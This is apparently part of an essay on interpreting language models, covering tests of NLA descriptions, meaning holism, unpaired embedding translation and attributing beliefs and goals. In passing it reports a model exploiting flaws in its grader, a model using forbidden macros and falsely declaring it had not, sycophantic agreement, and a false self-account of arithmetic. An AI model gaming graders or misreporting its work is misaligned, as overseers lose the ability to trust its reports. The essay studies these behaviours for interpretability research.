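Denamganaï tested how much a reader can learn from the released NLAs of two open models, using 96 real conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. A language model wrote short, true accounts of each conversation, covering aspects such as its topic or what the user did. It then wrote up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims. When the user was creating a "reality-shifting" adventure, for example, one false version called it "time-traveling". A language model acting as judge read the NLA's description of an activation from near the end of the conversation and picked the account that the description supported. Its score was the share of false versions that the true account beat, with ties counting as half, so guessing would give 0.5.

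A score above 0.5 doesn't prove that the description helped, because a rival may simply sound like an edited sentence. Denamganaï therefore repeated the test with a description from a different conversation and treated that score as a floor. The gain is how much of the distance from the floor to a perfect score the right description makes up:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{floor}}{1-\text{floor}}$$

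For Qwen, the judge scored 0.615 with the right description and 0.563 with the wrong one. The difference of 0.052 is about 12 per cent of the 0.437 between the lower score and a perfect score of 1. For Gemma, the gain was 26 per cent.

In an easier version of the test, the wrong options were accurate accounts of other conversations, so the judge only had to identify the right conversation. The table shows the gains for Qwen. The last column shows results for the harder test with the correct account reworded, to catch readers that rely on matching phrases.

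| Reader and evidence | Identifying the conversation | Picking the true account | Picking it after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reading the transcript | 94.7% | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Judge reading the NLA description | 73.3% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Reconstructor comparing each account with the description | 58.4% | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Linear probe reading the activation | 73.6% | 17.3% | 4.9% |

The descriptions are good evidence of which conversation the activation came from, but poor evidence of its details. Denamganaï attributes this to the training objective, which never requires a description to rule out a false alternative.

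The transcript was bound to do best because, as Denamganaï proves, a description can't contain more information about the conversation than the conversation itself. Denamganaï had also removed any rival that a judge reading the transcript failed to reject, which helps explain why the figures in the first row are so high. The NLA may account for only part of the gap. The probe did little better than the judge that read the descriptions, so some details may be missing from the activation or stored in a form that a linear probe can't read.

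### A private code?

The verbaliser and reconstructor might have developed a private code that outsiders can't read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of one in their NLAs. When they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, the reconstruction score fell only slightly. But a paraphrase test would miss a thorough version of the swap, in which every way of saying "tested" had changed places with a way of saying "not tested".

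An outside reader would notice such a swap, and Denamganaï tried this by having each NLA's reconstructor read the other's descriptions. On Qwen's descriptions, Gemma's reconstructor gained 18.1 per cent, about the same as the 17.8 per cent that Qwen's own reconstructor gained. On Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's own reconstructor had an advantage of 12 percentage points when the true account kept its original wording, but did worse than the outsider after the rewording. Gemma's NLA may therefore have some private conventions. They don't explain the poor results on picking the true account, which both NLAs share. (Both also came from the same developers, so this test could miss a quirk they had in common.)

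### Whether a hint caused the answer

Readers can learn facts in the transcript without an NLA, so Denamganaï also tested a fact about the model's processing, namely whether a hint had caused its answer. Qwen answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, first without help and then with a hint, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor favours D. If it answered B without the hint and D with it, the hint had caused the answer. Denamganaï also gave Qwen hints that pointed to the answer it had already chosen. In both cases the transcript shows a hint followed by a matching answer, so the run without the hint is needed to tell whether the hint changed the answer.

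A judge able to answer the questions correctly could do well without using any information about Qwen, because the hints that changed Qwen's answer always pointed to wrong options. Denamganaï therefore scored the questions with wrong hints separately. On every set of questions, readers of the NLA descriptions gained at most 8 per cent.

A linear probe on the activation just before the answer letter showed that it did contain information about whether the hint had caused the answer. For one set of questions, given one case where the hint had caused the answer and one where it had not, the probe would correctly identify which was which about 73 per cent of the time for Qwen and 87 per cent for Gemma. None of the 465 descriptions of Qwen's activations at that point, or the 630 of Gemma's, mentioned a hint. Descriptions of Qwen's activations at the end of the hint did reflect the hint's content,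 but they did so whether or not it had changed the answer.

An activation oracle for Gemma did no better. Denamganaï prompted it only with "Describe this text." and never asked it about the hint, so this was not a full test of oracles.

### Identifying a state and characterising it

Šekrst and Geld's distinction between identifying a state (picking out which one it is) and characterising it (saying what it does) helps to explain these results. They imagine a description whose first part reports that the state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and whose second part adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part to rebuild the activation. If so, replacing the second part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the rebuilt activation.

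They compare this with Kripke's point that a description can fix what a term refers to without giving its meaning. The length of a certain stick in Paris once fixed what "one metre" referred to, but "one metre" doesn't mean *the length of that stick*. Šekrst and Geld hold that a characterisation needs a test of the model's behaviour, such as the swap of Texas for California.

Some NLA text, such as "The model is about to rhyme with 'rabbit'", both identifies a state and characterises it. A true characterisation might be the shortest way to identify a state, and then training would favour it. Some confabulations also concern facts about the passage, such as Jonn Hart's real name, rather than what a state does. But Šekrst and Geld are right that the score only compares activations, so a characterisation gets no credit for being true.

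### Descriptions as hypotheses

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the descriptions as a source of hypotheses and checking those hypotheses by other means. In one of their examples, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply, and even before the message mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

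In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Claude answered 491 and didn't mention what the tool had returned. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the tool, and the researchers confirmed this by tracing how its features influenced one another.

Šekrst and Geld object that the advice works less well in the cases where interpreters most need it. Anyone who looks for faulty training data can find it, but there may be no independent record of a hidden goal or of a model's unspoken belief that it is being tested. In an auditing exercise, an AI agent with access to an NLA found that a Claude model was exploiting known flaws in the system that graded its answers. The researchers could confirm this because they had trained the model to do it, but nobody has that advantage with an ordinary model.

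The objection is fair for claims about what a model believes, because several kinds of state could explain the same behaviour. It is weaker for claims about what a state does, which an interpreter can test by steering the model or, as in the hint experiment, by rerunning it with one thing changed. The hint experiment also shows a limit of testing. Tests can rule out false hypotheses, but an interpreter who gets all her hypotheses from descriptions will never think of testing the hint if no description mentions it.

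### Before relying on a description

Suppose a bank's language model is about to reject a mortgage application, and an NLA describes the model's activation as "application from a nurse in York, rejected because of the postcode". An interpreter can begin by checking this description against the application. If the applicant is a teacher, the claim about the postcode also deserves less trust. Šekrst and Geld suggest measuring how often an NLA's checkable claims are false and assuming that its other claims are false at least as often. This is a sensible precaution, although the two rates may be unrelated.

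She should then generate several descriptions of the same activation and of its neighbours. If only one in ten mentions the postcode, the mention is probably noise. If most do, that is only moderate evidence, because the same verbaliser produced them all and may have learned to associate rejections with postcodes during its warm start.

She also needs to know whether this NLA's descriptions distinguish one reason from another. She can test this on applications where she knows the reason because changing a single detail reversed the decision. For each application, she lists the true reason with a few close alternatives, such as income or length of employment, and has someone use the description to choose between them. She then repeats the test with descriptions swapped in from other applications to get a baseline. If the right descriptions barely improve on the baseline, she shouldn't rely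 on what the NLA outputs about the postcode.

Next, she can change "postcode" to "income" in the description and give both versions to the reconstructor. If the two rebuilt activations are nearly the same, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim about the postcode. Otherwise, she can steer the model with the difference between them and see whether its decisions change as they should if the claim is true, using a random vector of the same size for comparison.

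Her most direct check is to submit the same application with a different postcode, which doesn't require the NLA. If the model now accepts it, the postcode made a difference. If the model still rejects it, the postcode was at most one of several sufficient reasons. She should run this check even if no NLA description has mentioned the postcode, because that omission is not evidence that the postcode played no part.

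## Comparing meanings across different models

Suppose an interpreter has labelled the features of a language model, and the developer then retrains it on newer text. She wants to know whether the new version still has the concepts she labelled, and whether a rival company's model has them too. She can't find out by comparing the numbers inside the models. As Ramidi and Scharp explain in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), even if a developer trains word vectors twice on the same text, the vector for "cat" will point in a different direction each time because each run starts from random numbers, but the relations between "cat" and other words will stay the same.

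That suits role-based theories, which hold that an expression gets its meaning from its relations to other expressions. But it raises an old problem for them, because retraining changes nearly all of those relations at least slightly.

### From roles to holism

Meaning holism is the view that the meanings of all the words in a language depend on one another. On a role-based theory, "squirrel" gets part of its meaning from the fact that people infer "It's an animal" from "It's a squirrel". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014), "animal" is similarly linked to "koala", and "koala" to "Australia". If a word's meaning depends on the meanings of the words it is linked to, a change in the meaning of "Australia" will eventually change the meaning of "squirrel".

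A role-based theorist could try to stop the spread by counting only a few of the links. She might say, for example, that "kill" gets its meaning only from "cause" and "die". She would then need a principled way to separate the inferences that belong to a word's meaning from those that only reflect beliefs about the world, and Quine argued that there isn't one. A network's weights don't provide one either, since nothing in them marks some links as definitions and others as facts.

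Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that holism makes meaning unstable. If every relation matters to a word's meaning, two people mean the same thing by a word only if they agree about everything. They also can't disagree, because disagreement requires a single claim that one accepts and the other rejects.

Imagine again that Texas moves its capital to Houston. The developer retrains a model on news of the move, and the model now answers "Houston" instead of "Austin". Most people would say the model has a new answer to the same question. But if strict holism is true, the retraining has also changed what "Texas" and "capital" mean in the model's output, so the old and new answers don't conflict. Researchers then also couldn't generalize about models that share a concept, such as refusal, because no two models would share one.

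Some holists reply by dividing a word's meaning into wide meaning, which is roughly what the word refers to, and narrow meaning, which is its role. "Texas" refers to the same state before and after retraining, so the two answers do conflict even though the word's role has changed. Fodor and Lepore asked what connects the two kinds of meaning, and why a word couldn't have the same role as "water" but refer to the number four. For a model's words, at least part of the answer is that the same body of text supplies both the role and the causal chain leading back to water. Activations have no such chain, so an interpreter who wants to compare internal states still has to compare their roles.

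### Churchland's space and its dimensions

Holists more often reply that communication requires only similar meanings. It is hard to say what makes meanings similar. Two people might seem to have similar concepts of a cat because they both believe that cats make good pets and are smaller than dogs. But this assumes that they mean the same thing by "pet" and "dog", which holism puts in doubt.

Paul Churchland proposed a measure of similarity that doesn't rely on shared beliefs. He treated the activity of a group of neurons as a point in a space, so that two states are similar in content if their points are close together. Fodor and Lepore answered that closeness depends on what the dimensions are. If one dimension stands for blueness and another for height, Churchland has to explain why those properties are dimensions when others are not. Adding another dimension may also put points that were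 close together far apart. And a measure of distance within one space doesn't provide a way to compare it with a space that has a different number of dimensions, although Churchland later proposed a mathematical method for doing so.

Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, defend a similar approach for language models. The dimensions of a word-vector space don't stand for properties such as blueness, so nobody has to justify choosing those properties. Developers can adjust the number of dimensions by checking how well the model performs. More importantly, Grindrod and colleagues identify a word's meaning with its relations to other words, not its coordinates. An interpreter can therefore compare a word's nearest neighbours in two spaces even if the spaces have different numbers of dimensions.

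### Adding Hemingway to Stein

Grindrod and colleagues then measured how unstable these relations are. Their first corpus was Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, about 522,000 words long. They gave each word a vector by counting which words occurred within ten places of it, and listed the words with the most similar vectors. They then added a short story by Ernest Hemingway of less than 1,500 words and repeated the process. In a larger test, they trained Word2vec on about 143 million words of Wikipedia, then again with the whole Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy added, which made the corpus about 15 per cent longer.

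| Word | Uses in the original corpus | Uses in the added text | Nearest words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "know" | 1,405 | 3 | The same nine in the same order |
| "glass" | 2 | 5 | Nine new ones |
| "can" | Not reported | Not reported | The same ten, with the last two swapped |
| "atomism" | 9 | 662 | Seven of the original ten |

Fodor and Lepore were right that a small addition affects everything. Even the similarity between "know" and "understand" rose from 0.95231 to 0.95284. But the order of the neighbours of "know" didn't change, and it would be odd to say that the word had a new meaning. The neighbours of "glass" had included "chandeliers" and "prisms", but after the addition they included "saucer" and "waiter", because Hemingway's story is set in a café. Grindrod and colleagues consider this kind of instability a virtue, since a theory of meaning should register when people start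 using a word differently.

They are right about that, although four words are a small sample. Word2vec also starts from random numbers, so "atomism" might have gained some new neighbours even if they had retrained the model on the same Wikipedia articles. They acknowledge the randomness but don't report such a comparison, and anyone repeating the test should include one.

The test also relies on spelling to count "understand" as the same neighbour in both lists, which is reasonable for two models of English. But networks' internal states have no spellings, so an interpreter must already have matched the neighbours across two networks to say that a state has the same ones in both. Fodor and Lepore complained about this circularity.

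### Meaning without reference

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that language models have meanings because of the roles their internal states play in relation to one another. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, counts them among those who think that models have inferential but not referential semantics, which means that models capture how expressions relate to each other but not to things in the world. Piantadosi and Hill don't think a lack of reference rules out meaning, because many meaningful terms don't seem to refer to anything.

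Ramidi and Scharp note that the vector for "dragon" is close to those for "serpent" and "monster" in English, and that the Portuguese word for a dragon has a matching place among Portuguese words. The two words plausibly share a meaning, even though there are no dragons for them to refer to. Søgaard adds that models do well on tests of synonyms, analogies and entailment, and that most are too small to have memorised more than a fraction of their training text. To work out that someone who bought a car bought a vehicle, for example, a model must have learned something about how "car" and "vehicle" are related.

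This is a good argument that models have one important part of meaning, but a weaker argument that role is all there is to meaning. Before anyone knows the chemistry, the word "water" has the same role on Earth, where it refers to H2O, as on Twin Earth, where it refers to a different liquid, XYZ. Someone who compares two models by role alone would conclude that they share a concept of water, even if one learned the word from people who were talking about XYZ.

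### Three points and their copies

A match between two models' states might not need spelling if the relations among the states were distinctive enough. Suppose one model has states A, B and C, another has X, Y and Z, and an interpreter knows only the distances between the states within each model. There are six ways to pair them up. A pairing $\pi$ preserves the structure if, for every two states $i$ and $j$,

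$$d_1(i,j)=d_2(\pi(i),\pi(j))$$

If the three states in each model form a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5, only one pairing preserves the distances. Each state has to go with the state opposite the side of the same length in the other triangle. If the sides are 3, 3 and 5, two pairings work, because swapping the states at the ends of the longest side leaves the distances unchanged. If all three sides are equal, all six pairings work. Structure alone therefore determines a unique match only when it has no symmetries.

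The distances in two real models are never exactly equal, so a program has to look for the pairing that makes them match most closely. Near-symmetries then matter as well, because if the distances are 3, 3.1 and 5, an error of 0.2 is enough to make the wrong pairing look better. More states can help, since each has to fit with all the others, but the number of possible pairings grows very quickly, reaching about 2.4 billion billion for twenty states.

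### Translating embeddings without a dictionary

Search engines and similar programs often store a whole passage as an embedding, a single list of numbers. Different models produce incompatible embeddings of the same passage. The usual way to translate between them is to run many passages through both models and learn from the pairs. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, which learns to translate without pairs. It uses a million embeddings from each model, all of different passages.

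Vec2vec translates each embedding from one model into a shared space and from there into the other model's space. During training, another network learns to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, and vec2vec learns to produce translations that are harder to distinguish. Training also penalizes vec2vec if translating an embedding there and back changes it, or if translation changes how similar the embeddings are to each other.

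Jha and colleagues tested vec2vec on five text models, translating in all 20 directions between them. For each translated embedding, they checked whether the closest of 8,192 candidates was the other model's embedding of the same passage. This was true for 82 to 100 per cent of passages, depending on the models. Six of the 20 results are less impressive because they are for translations between models whose developers all started from BERT. Those models' embeddings matched 99 to 100 per cent of the time without any translation. In the other 14 directions, untranslated embeddings almost never matched.

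These results were for the kind of text used in training, questions and answers based on Wikipedia. Accuracy ranged from 1 to 100 per cent on medical records, and from 0 to 72 per cent for translation to or from CLIP, a model trained partly on images. Training was also unreliable, so Jha and colleagues reported the best of several runs. When Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) reran vec2vec on the Wikipedia questions, an average of 41 per cent of the candidates were closer than the right one, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

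Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, obtained more reliable results with a method much closer to the triangle example. The program sorts each model's embeddings into 20 clusters and calculates how similar the cluster centres are to each other. It then looks for the pairing of centres that makes the two tables of similarities, $S^A$ and $S^B$, agree best:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\sum_{i,j}S^A_{ij}\,S^B_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}$$

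The program does this 30 times with different clusters, combines the results into a rough match between individual embeddings, and finds the rotation that fits it best. It then repeatedly matches the rotated embeddings to their nearest neighbours and adjusts the rotation. The program was 96 to 100 per cent accurate on the same five models, using about 50,000 passages and taking less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. This would be hard to explain unless the models organised these passages in very similar ways.

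### Matching images to captions

All five models learned from text, so their similarity may not be surprising. In October 2026, Schnaus and colleagues tried the harder task of matching image models with language models in *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*. Their program, GeoWarP, also begins by matching clusters, then alternates between pairing individual images with captions and finding the best rotation. It is never given an image together with its caption.

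On average across 21 combinations of models, 15.4 per cent of the captions were closer to an image than its own caption was, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, gets 0.06 per cent. When the images and captions came from different collections, so that no image had a caption in the set, the average was 23.6 per cent.

Schnaus and colleagues also had the program label photographs by finding the closest class name. With ten classes, it was right 47.4 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. With 100 classes of everyday objects and animals, the correct class was among its top five 26.5 to 30.1 per cent of the time, depending on the set of photographs, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. The program can usually distinguish an outdoor scene from a kitchen, but it can't reliably match a particular kitchen to its caption.

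GeoWarP works best on models whose embeddings have a similar structure, and fails when the structures differ too much. The standard ways of measuring this similarity need matched image-caption pairs, so the people who most need the method, those with no pairs, can't yet tell whether a match is reliable. Even a few pairs help a great deal. With 20, GeoWarP matched or beat five of seven rival methods that used 1,000.

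### How much structure models share

Both programs are motivated by the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed by Minyoung Huh and colleagues in 2024. They observed that larger and more capable models represent things in increasingly similar ways, even if some learned from images and others from text. They hypothesized that the models are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the analogy, images and texts are the shadows, and models that learn from different shadows come to represent the same world behind them.

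Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some of this convergence comes from how researchers measure it. One standard score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities among items in one model with those in the other. With many dimensions and few items, the score is well above zero even for unrelated models. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more layers to compare, so their highest score is more likely to be high by chance. Larger models are usually both wider and deeper, so both effects make them look more alike.

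To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that each image went with the wrong caption, and recalculated the highest score many times. If $s$ is the real score and $\tau$ is the level that only 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

For example, if the real score is 0.40 and $\tau$ is 0.25, the corrected score is 0.20. Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. But a score based on whether the two models agree about each item's ten nearest neighbours kept a correlation of about 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which things are near which, but not on the distances. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and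 present it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) arrange such measures from weak to strong. They point out that the Platonic hypothesis claims very strong agreement, while the evidence for it comes from neighbour overlap, one of the weakest measures. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) concludes that images and text share only coarse structure. Schnaus and colleagues likewise found more agreement about broad clusters than about close neighbours. Gröger and colleagues' result seems to conflict with this, but they used only 1,024 items. In a set that small, the ten nearest neighbours of a spaniel might include cats and horses, so agreement about neighbours could be fairly coarse too.

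An interpreter can therefore expect an image model and a language model to share something like a concept of animals, but she needs separate evidence before concluding that they share a concept of spaniels.

### What the structure is a structure of

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that agreement between models doesn't establish what either of them represents. A state that is active for dogs and for horses in poor light has the disjunction problem no matter how many models have a similar state. Suppose two companies train image classifiers on the same 20 photographs, in which every wolf has snow behind it. The classifiers' internal states might match almost perfectly, and both might be detecting snow rather than wolves. Landau and Keren think the convergence may show only that plenty of training data leads different models to organise information in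 similar, useful ways. To find out what the states represent, researchers would have to study how later parts of each network use them.

Landau and Keren also take Gröger and colleagues' correction to show that the disjunction problem has practical consequences. This is less convincing, because the correction removes similarities that arise by chance, and two snow detectors don't resemble each other by chance.

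The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general objection in 1928, against Bertrand Russell's view that we can know only the structure of the physical world. Newman replied that any collection of things has any structure you like, as long as there are enough of them. Take three states at distances 3, 4 and 5, and take a spoon, a hat and a candle. Pair the states with the objects in any way, and define a new relation that assigns to each pair of objects the distance between the corresponding states. The objects now have exactly the structure of the states. In general, if $R$ is a relation among the states and $f$ pairs each state with a different object, then

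$$R'=\{(f(a),f(b)):(a,b)\in R\}$$

is a relation among the objects with the same structure. Being told only that *some* relation among things in the world has the same structure as a model's states therefore tells us almost nothing except how many things there are.

Newman's objection doesn't make the matches between models trivial, because Dar and Schnaus and colleagues measured similarity the same way in both models and didn't invent a relation to fit the result. Their programs could also have failed, and GeoWarP did fail for some pairs of models.

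The objection matters more for the claim that the shared structure is the structure of reality. Anyone who makes this claim has to say which relation in the world the models' similarities correspond to. As Ramidi and Scharp describe it, Huh and colleagues do have an answer. The relation is how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

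If every image and every text recorded exactly one event, and no two events produced the same record, this quantity would be the same for images and texts. Models that learned it would have the same structure, apart from a rotation. So the hypothesis has content, but it depends on a very unrealistic assumption. Ramidi and Scharp object that much writing doesn't record events at all. The matching positions of "dragon" in English and Portuguese, for instance, can't be due to events involving dragons. They accept that models share a structure but deny that this is any reason to think it is the fundamental structure of reality.

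Søgaard draws a more modest conclusion from unpaired matching. He argues that if language models had learned only how expressions relate to each other, it would be impossible to extract a bilingual dictionary from their vectors without example translations. Since it is possible, he concludes that they have also learned what he calls weak referential semantics, a relation to some other representation of the world, such as an image model's, rather than to the world itself. The first step of this argument is doubtful, because if words in two languages have similar enough roles, a program could compile the dictionary by matching roles, even for words like "dragon" that refer to nothing real. Matches between language and images are better evidence for Søgaard's conclusion, because an image model's states depend on what is in the picture and not on what people write about it.

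### Whether successful matching answers Quine

Quine's translator can see the rabbit when the speaker says "Gavagai". Programs like Dar's have no comparable evidence, since they never receive two embeddings of the same passage, yet they find the right match nearly every time. This is strong evidence that underdetermination is less of a problem in practice than one might fear.

Matching doesn't determine what the matched states refer to. Suppose the program pairs a state in one model with a state in another, and both are active when the text is about rabbits. Both could stand for rabbits, or both could stand for undetached rabbit parts. The permutation argument also applies. If an interpreter shifts what every state in both models stands for, from Paris to Rome and so on, the pairs don't change. Successful matching helps only if she already knows what one model's states stand for. She then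 has good reason to apply that interpretation to the other model. Quine would have accepted this, because he thought a translator could sensibly ask what a foreign word refers to once she took her own language for granted.

The evidence on Quine's conjecture about whole sentences is suggestive. A rival translation would have to preserve the similarities among thousands of passages, which is demanding. But the text models that Dar matched learned from similar kinds of writing, whereas Quine imagined a completely unfamiliar language. Mikel Artetxe and colleagues, whose work Ramidi and Scharp describe, came closer to his case by matching word vectors for English and Finnish without a dictionary. Even so, these programs stop once they find one good match, so they can't show that there isn't another. Researchers learned how many explanations fitted a tiny XOR network only when they set out to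 count them.

### Carrying a label over to a retrained model

Comparing a model with its retrained version is easier than the task Schnaus and colleagues took on, because the interpreter can give both versions the same texts. Suppose she labelled a direction "Texas" in the old version, and the developer then retrained the model on news that Houston is now the state capital.

1. She runs a few thousand texts through both versions and finds the rotation that best turns the old activations into the new ones. She then tests it on texts that she left out. If it does badly on those, she has no reliable way to carry any label over.
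2. She applies the rotation to the old "Texas" direction and compares its neighbours in the two versions. For a baseline, she would ideally do the same with a model that the developer retrained on the *old* text from a new random start.
3. She repeats the intervention that supported the label in the first place. If replacing Texas with California used to change the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", the rotated directions should now change it from "Houston" to "Sacramento".
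4. She looks at which relations have changed. If the direction has a weaker link to Austin and a stronger one to Houston, but still has its old links to Dallas, ranches and the Gulf of Mexico, she can reasonably say that the model has the same concept and new information about it. If its neighbours are now mostly software terms, the developer may have trained the model on documents in which "Texas" is the name of a product.

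How much change she should tolerate depends on what she uses the label for. Akeel Bilgrami, a holist discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that only some of a person's beliefs about a thing matter in a given conversation. Someone who offers a guest sugar for their coffee needs the guest to know that sugar is sweet, but they needn't agree about where it comes from. Similarly, a company that uses the "Texas" direction only to send customers' questions to the right regional office can keep the label after the retraining, but one that uses it to check answers in a geography quiz should first test it on questions about the capital.

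## Attributing beliefs and goals

Belief, supposition and desire are propositional attitudes, which are states directed at something that can be true or false. Labels on a model's features are not enough to determine what it believes, supposes or wants. An interpreter has to attribute these attitudes together, because what a system does depends on both what it believes and what it wants.

### From Kurt's words to a network's weights

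In 1973 Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out what a stranger believes and means if she knew neither to begin with. He called this task radical interpretation. In his example, Kurt accepts the sentence "Es regnet". If the interpreter knew either what Kurt believed about the weather or what the sentence meant, she could work out the other. Davidson's solution is for her to assume that Kurt is mostly right about obvious things. She notices that he accepts the sentence when it is raining nearby and rejects it when it is dry, so she takes it to mean that it is raining. Once she has interpreted enough sentences this way, she can start to identify his mistakes, such as taking water from a lawn sprinkler for rain.

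Davidson's interpreter relies entirely on behaviour. This fits interpretationism, which Lederman and Mahowald define as the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lewis, replying to Davidson in 1974, gave the interpreter far more information. She knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the state of his brain, and has to derive his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Lewis didn't consider this a real-life task, since nobody knows that much about a person.

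Chalmers proposes a version of radical interpretation for AI systems. The interpreter starts from the computational facts, which for a neural network are its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and adds any relevant facts about its environment. Researchers can record nearly all of these facts, so this version is much closer to a practical task, but they still lack an agreed theory of how the facts determine beliefs and desires.

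The extra facts are useful because different combinations of belief and desire can explain the same behaviour. Suppose a chess program moves its queen to a square where a pawn can take it. It may want to win and have overlooked the pawn, or it may have seen the pawn and want to let a beginner win. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a similar case from Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. The model was instructed not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut, but it used one and added a line to its script declaring that it had not. It could have lost track of what it had done, or it could have been trying to mislead whoever graded the work. An NLA's descriptions of its activations mentioned a grader and described the line as a trick. That favours the second explanation, although NLA descriptions contain many false claims.

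### Kill, humans and a log of thoughts

Many interpretability methods identify concepts, but Chalmers argues that this is not enough. If features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even the complete proposition would not show whether the model believes it or has it as a goal. For example, a bank's model could represent some group of people as often being refused loans in either way.

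Chalmers therefore proposes a system that would log a model's attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then 80 per cent confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log is impossible, because anyone who believes one thing arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it, such as "Madrid is in Spain or pigs can fly". The log could cover only attitudes active at the time, which a network would encode in its activations, and leave out inactive beliefs stored in its weights. Keeping such a log doesn't require assuming that the model has a mind. Even a thermostat has a goal in a loose sense, since it works to bring a room to a certain temperature, and Chalmers thinks that attitudes in this loose sense can still explain behaviour.

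No existing method can produce such a log, but several could contribute to one. Causal tracing identifies the activations a model needs to state a particular fact. In 2022 Meng and colleagues gave the model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completed with "Paris". They corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until the answer changed, then restored the original activations one location at a time to see which restorations brought "Paris" back. Certain activations in a middle layer were especially important. When researchers retrained that layer to produce "Rome", the model also generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. Causal tracing works on whole propositions, but it handles one fact at a time, and researchers have to choose the fact in advance.

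Probes have the same limitation. Belinda Li and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a model reading about a miniature world represented a key as being in a chest, but each such proposition needed its own probe. Feng and colleagues (2024) made the method more flexible by using one probe that detects names, another that detects countries, and a third that detects which name goes with which country. Together they can produce "Greg lives in Italy" without a probe for that sentence. Probes that could do the same for "don't", "kill" and "humans" would solve much of the problem about concepts. They would not reveal goals, however, because training a probe requires knowing the right answers, and researchers rarely have independent knowledge of a model's goals.

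Sparse autoencoders are the most promising method for an open-ended log because they don't require anyone to choose a proposition in advance. One that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, but only about 100 were active at a time, so a program could list the active ones. However, most of the features seem to stand for concepts rather than propositions, if they stand for anything, and no set of features could include one for every proposition. Some features may not even stand for a concept. A feature labelled "sycophancy" was active when the model was being sycophantic, but people can flatter someone without having the concept of flattery. Chalmers suggests combining sparse autoencoders with probes like those of Feng and colleagues, and expects the work to take decades.

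### Where charity misleads

Davidson's assumption that Kurt is mostly right is a form of the principle of charity. In the form Lewis preferred, the interpreter should also attribute the mistakes she would have made with Karl's evidence and training. The two forms can support different interpretations of a language model. If nearly all its training texts repeat a popular myth, Davidson's form counts against attributing the myth to the model, and Lewis's counts in favour.

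The principle of charity works only on suitable questions. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that someone interpreting a foreign speaker should start with questions like whether there are chairs in the room, not with monetary policy. A text-only model can't see the room, so its interpreter would have to start with well-known facts, such as that Paris is in France.

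Even then, she needs to know which sentences the model accepts, and training can make this hard to tell. Developers train chatbots on people's ratings, which rewards the chatbots for telling users what they like to hear. Suppose an interpreter who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia gets a chatbot to agree with her. She thinks the chatbot is right, so the principle of charity gives her no reason to be suspicious. To guard against this, she can ask without revealing her opinion, or have a second user express the opposite opinion. If the chatbot agrees with both of them, its agreement is evidence of the users' beliefs rather than its own.

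Role play causes a different mistake. If a user asks for the diary of a sea captain who is sure that the Earth is flat, the beliefs in the diary are the captain's. An interpreter who applied the principle of charity directly to the text would either credit the model with those beliefs or look for a strained reading on which they were true. Goals need the same care, because a model writing a villain's lines may produce a detailed plan to poison somebody. To distinguish the model's attitudes from a character's, the interpreter can look for attitudes that persist when the user asks for something else. This test is less useful for the role of helpful assistant, because developers trained the model to play it in almost every conversation, so the assistant's attitudes would persist too.

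Charity also provides weaker evidence when the speaker learned by imitating human text. If an interpreter can make good sense of nearly everything a stranger says, the best explanation is normally that the stranger has coherent beliefs. A language model's output tends to make sense because the people who wrote its training texts had coherent beliefs, so the output might make sense even if the model had no beliefs. For example, Claude gave a sensible but false account of how it added 36 and 59, and a charitable interpreter would have believed it.

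### Maximising knowledge

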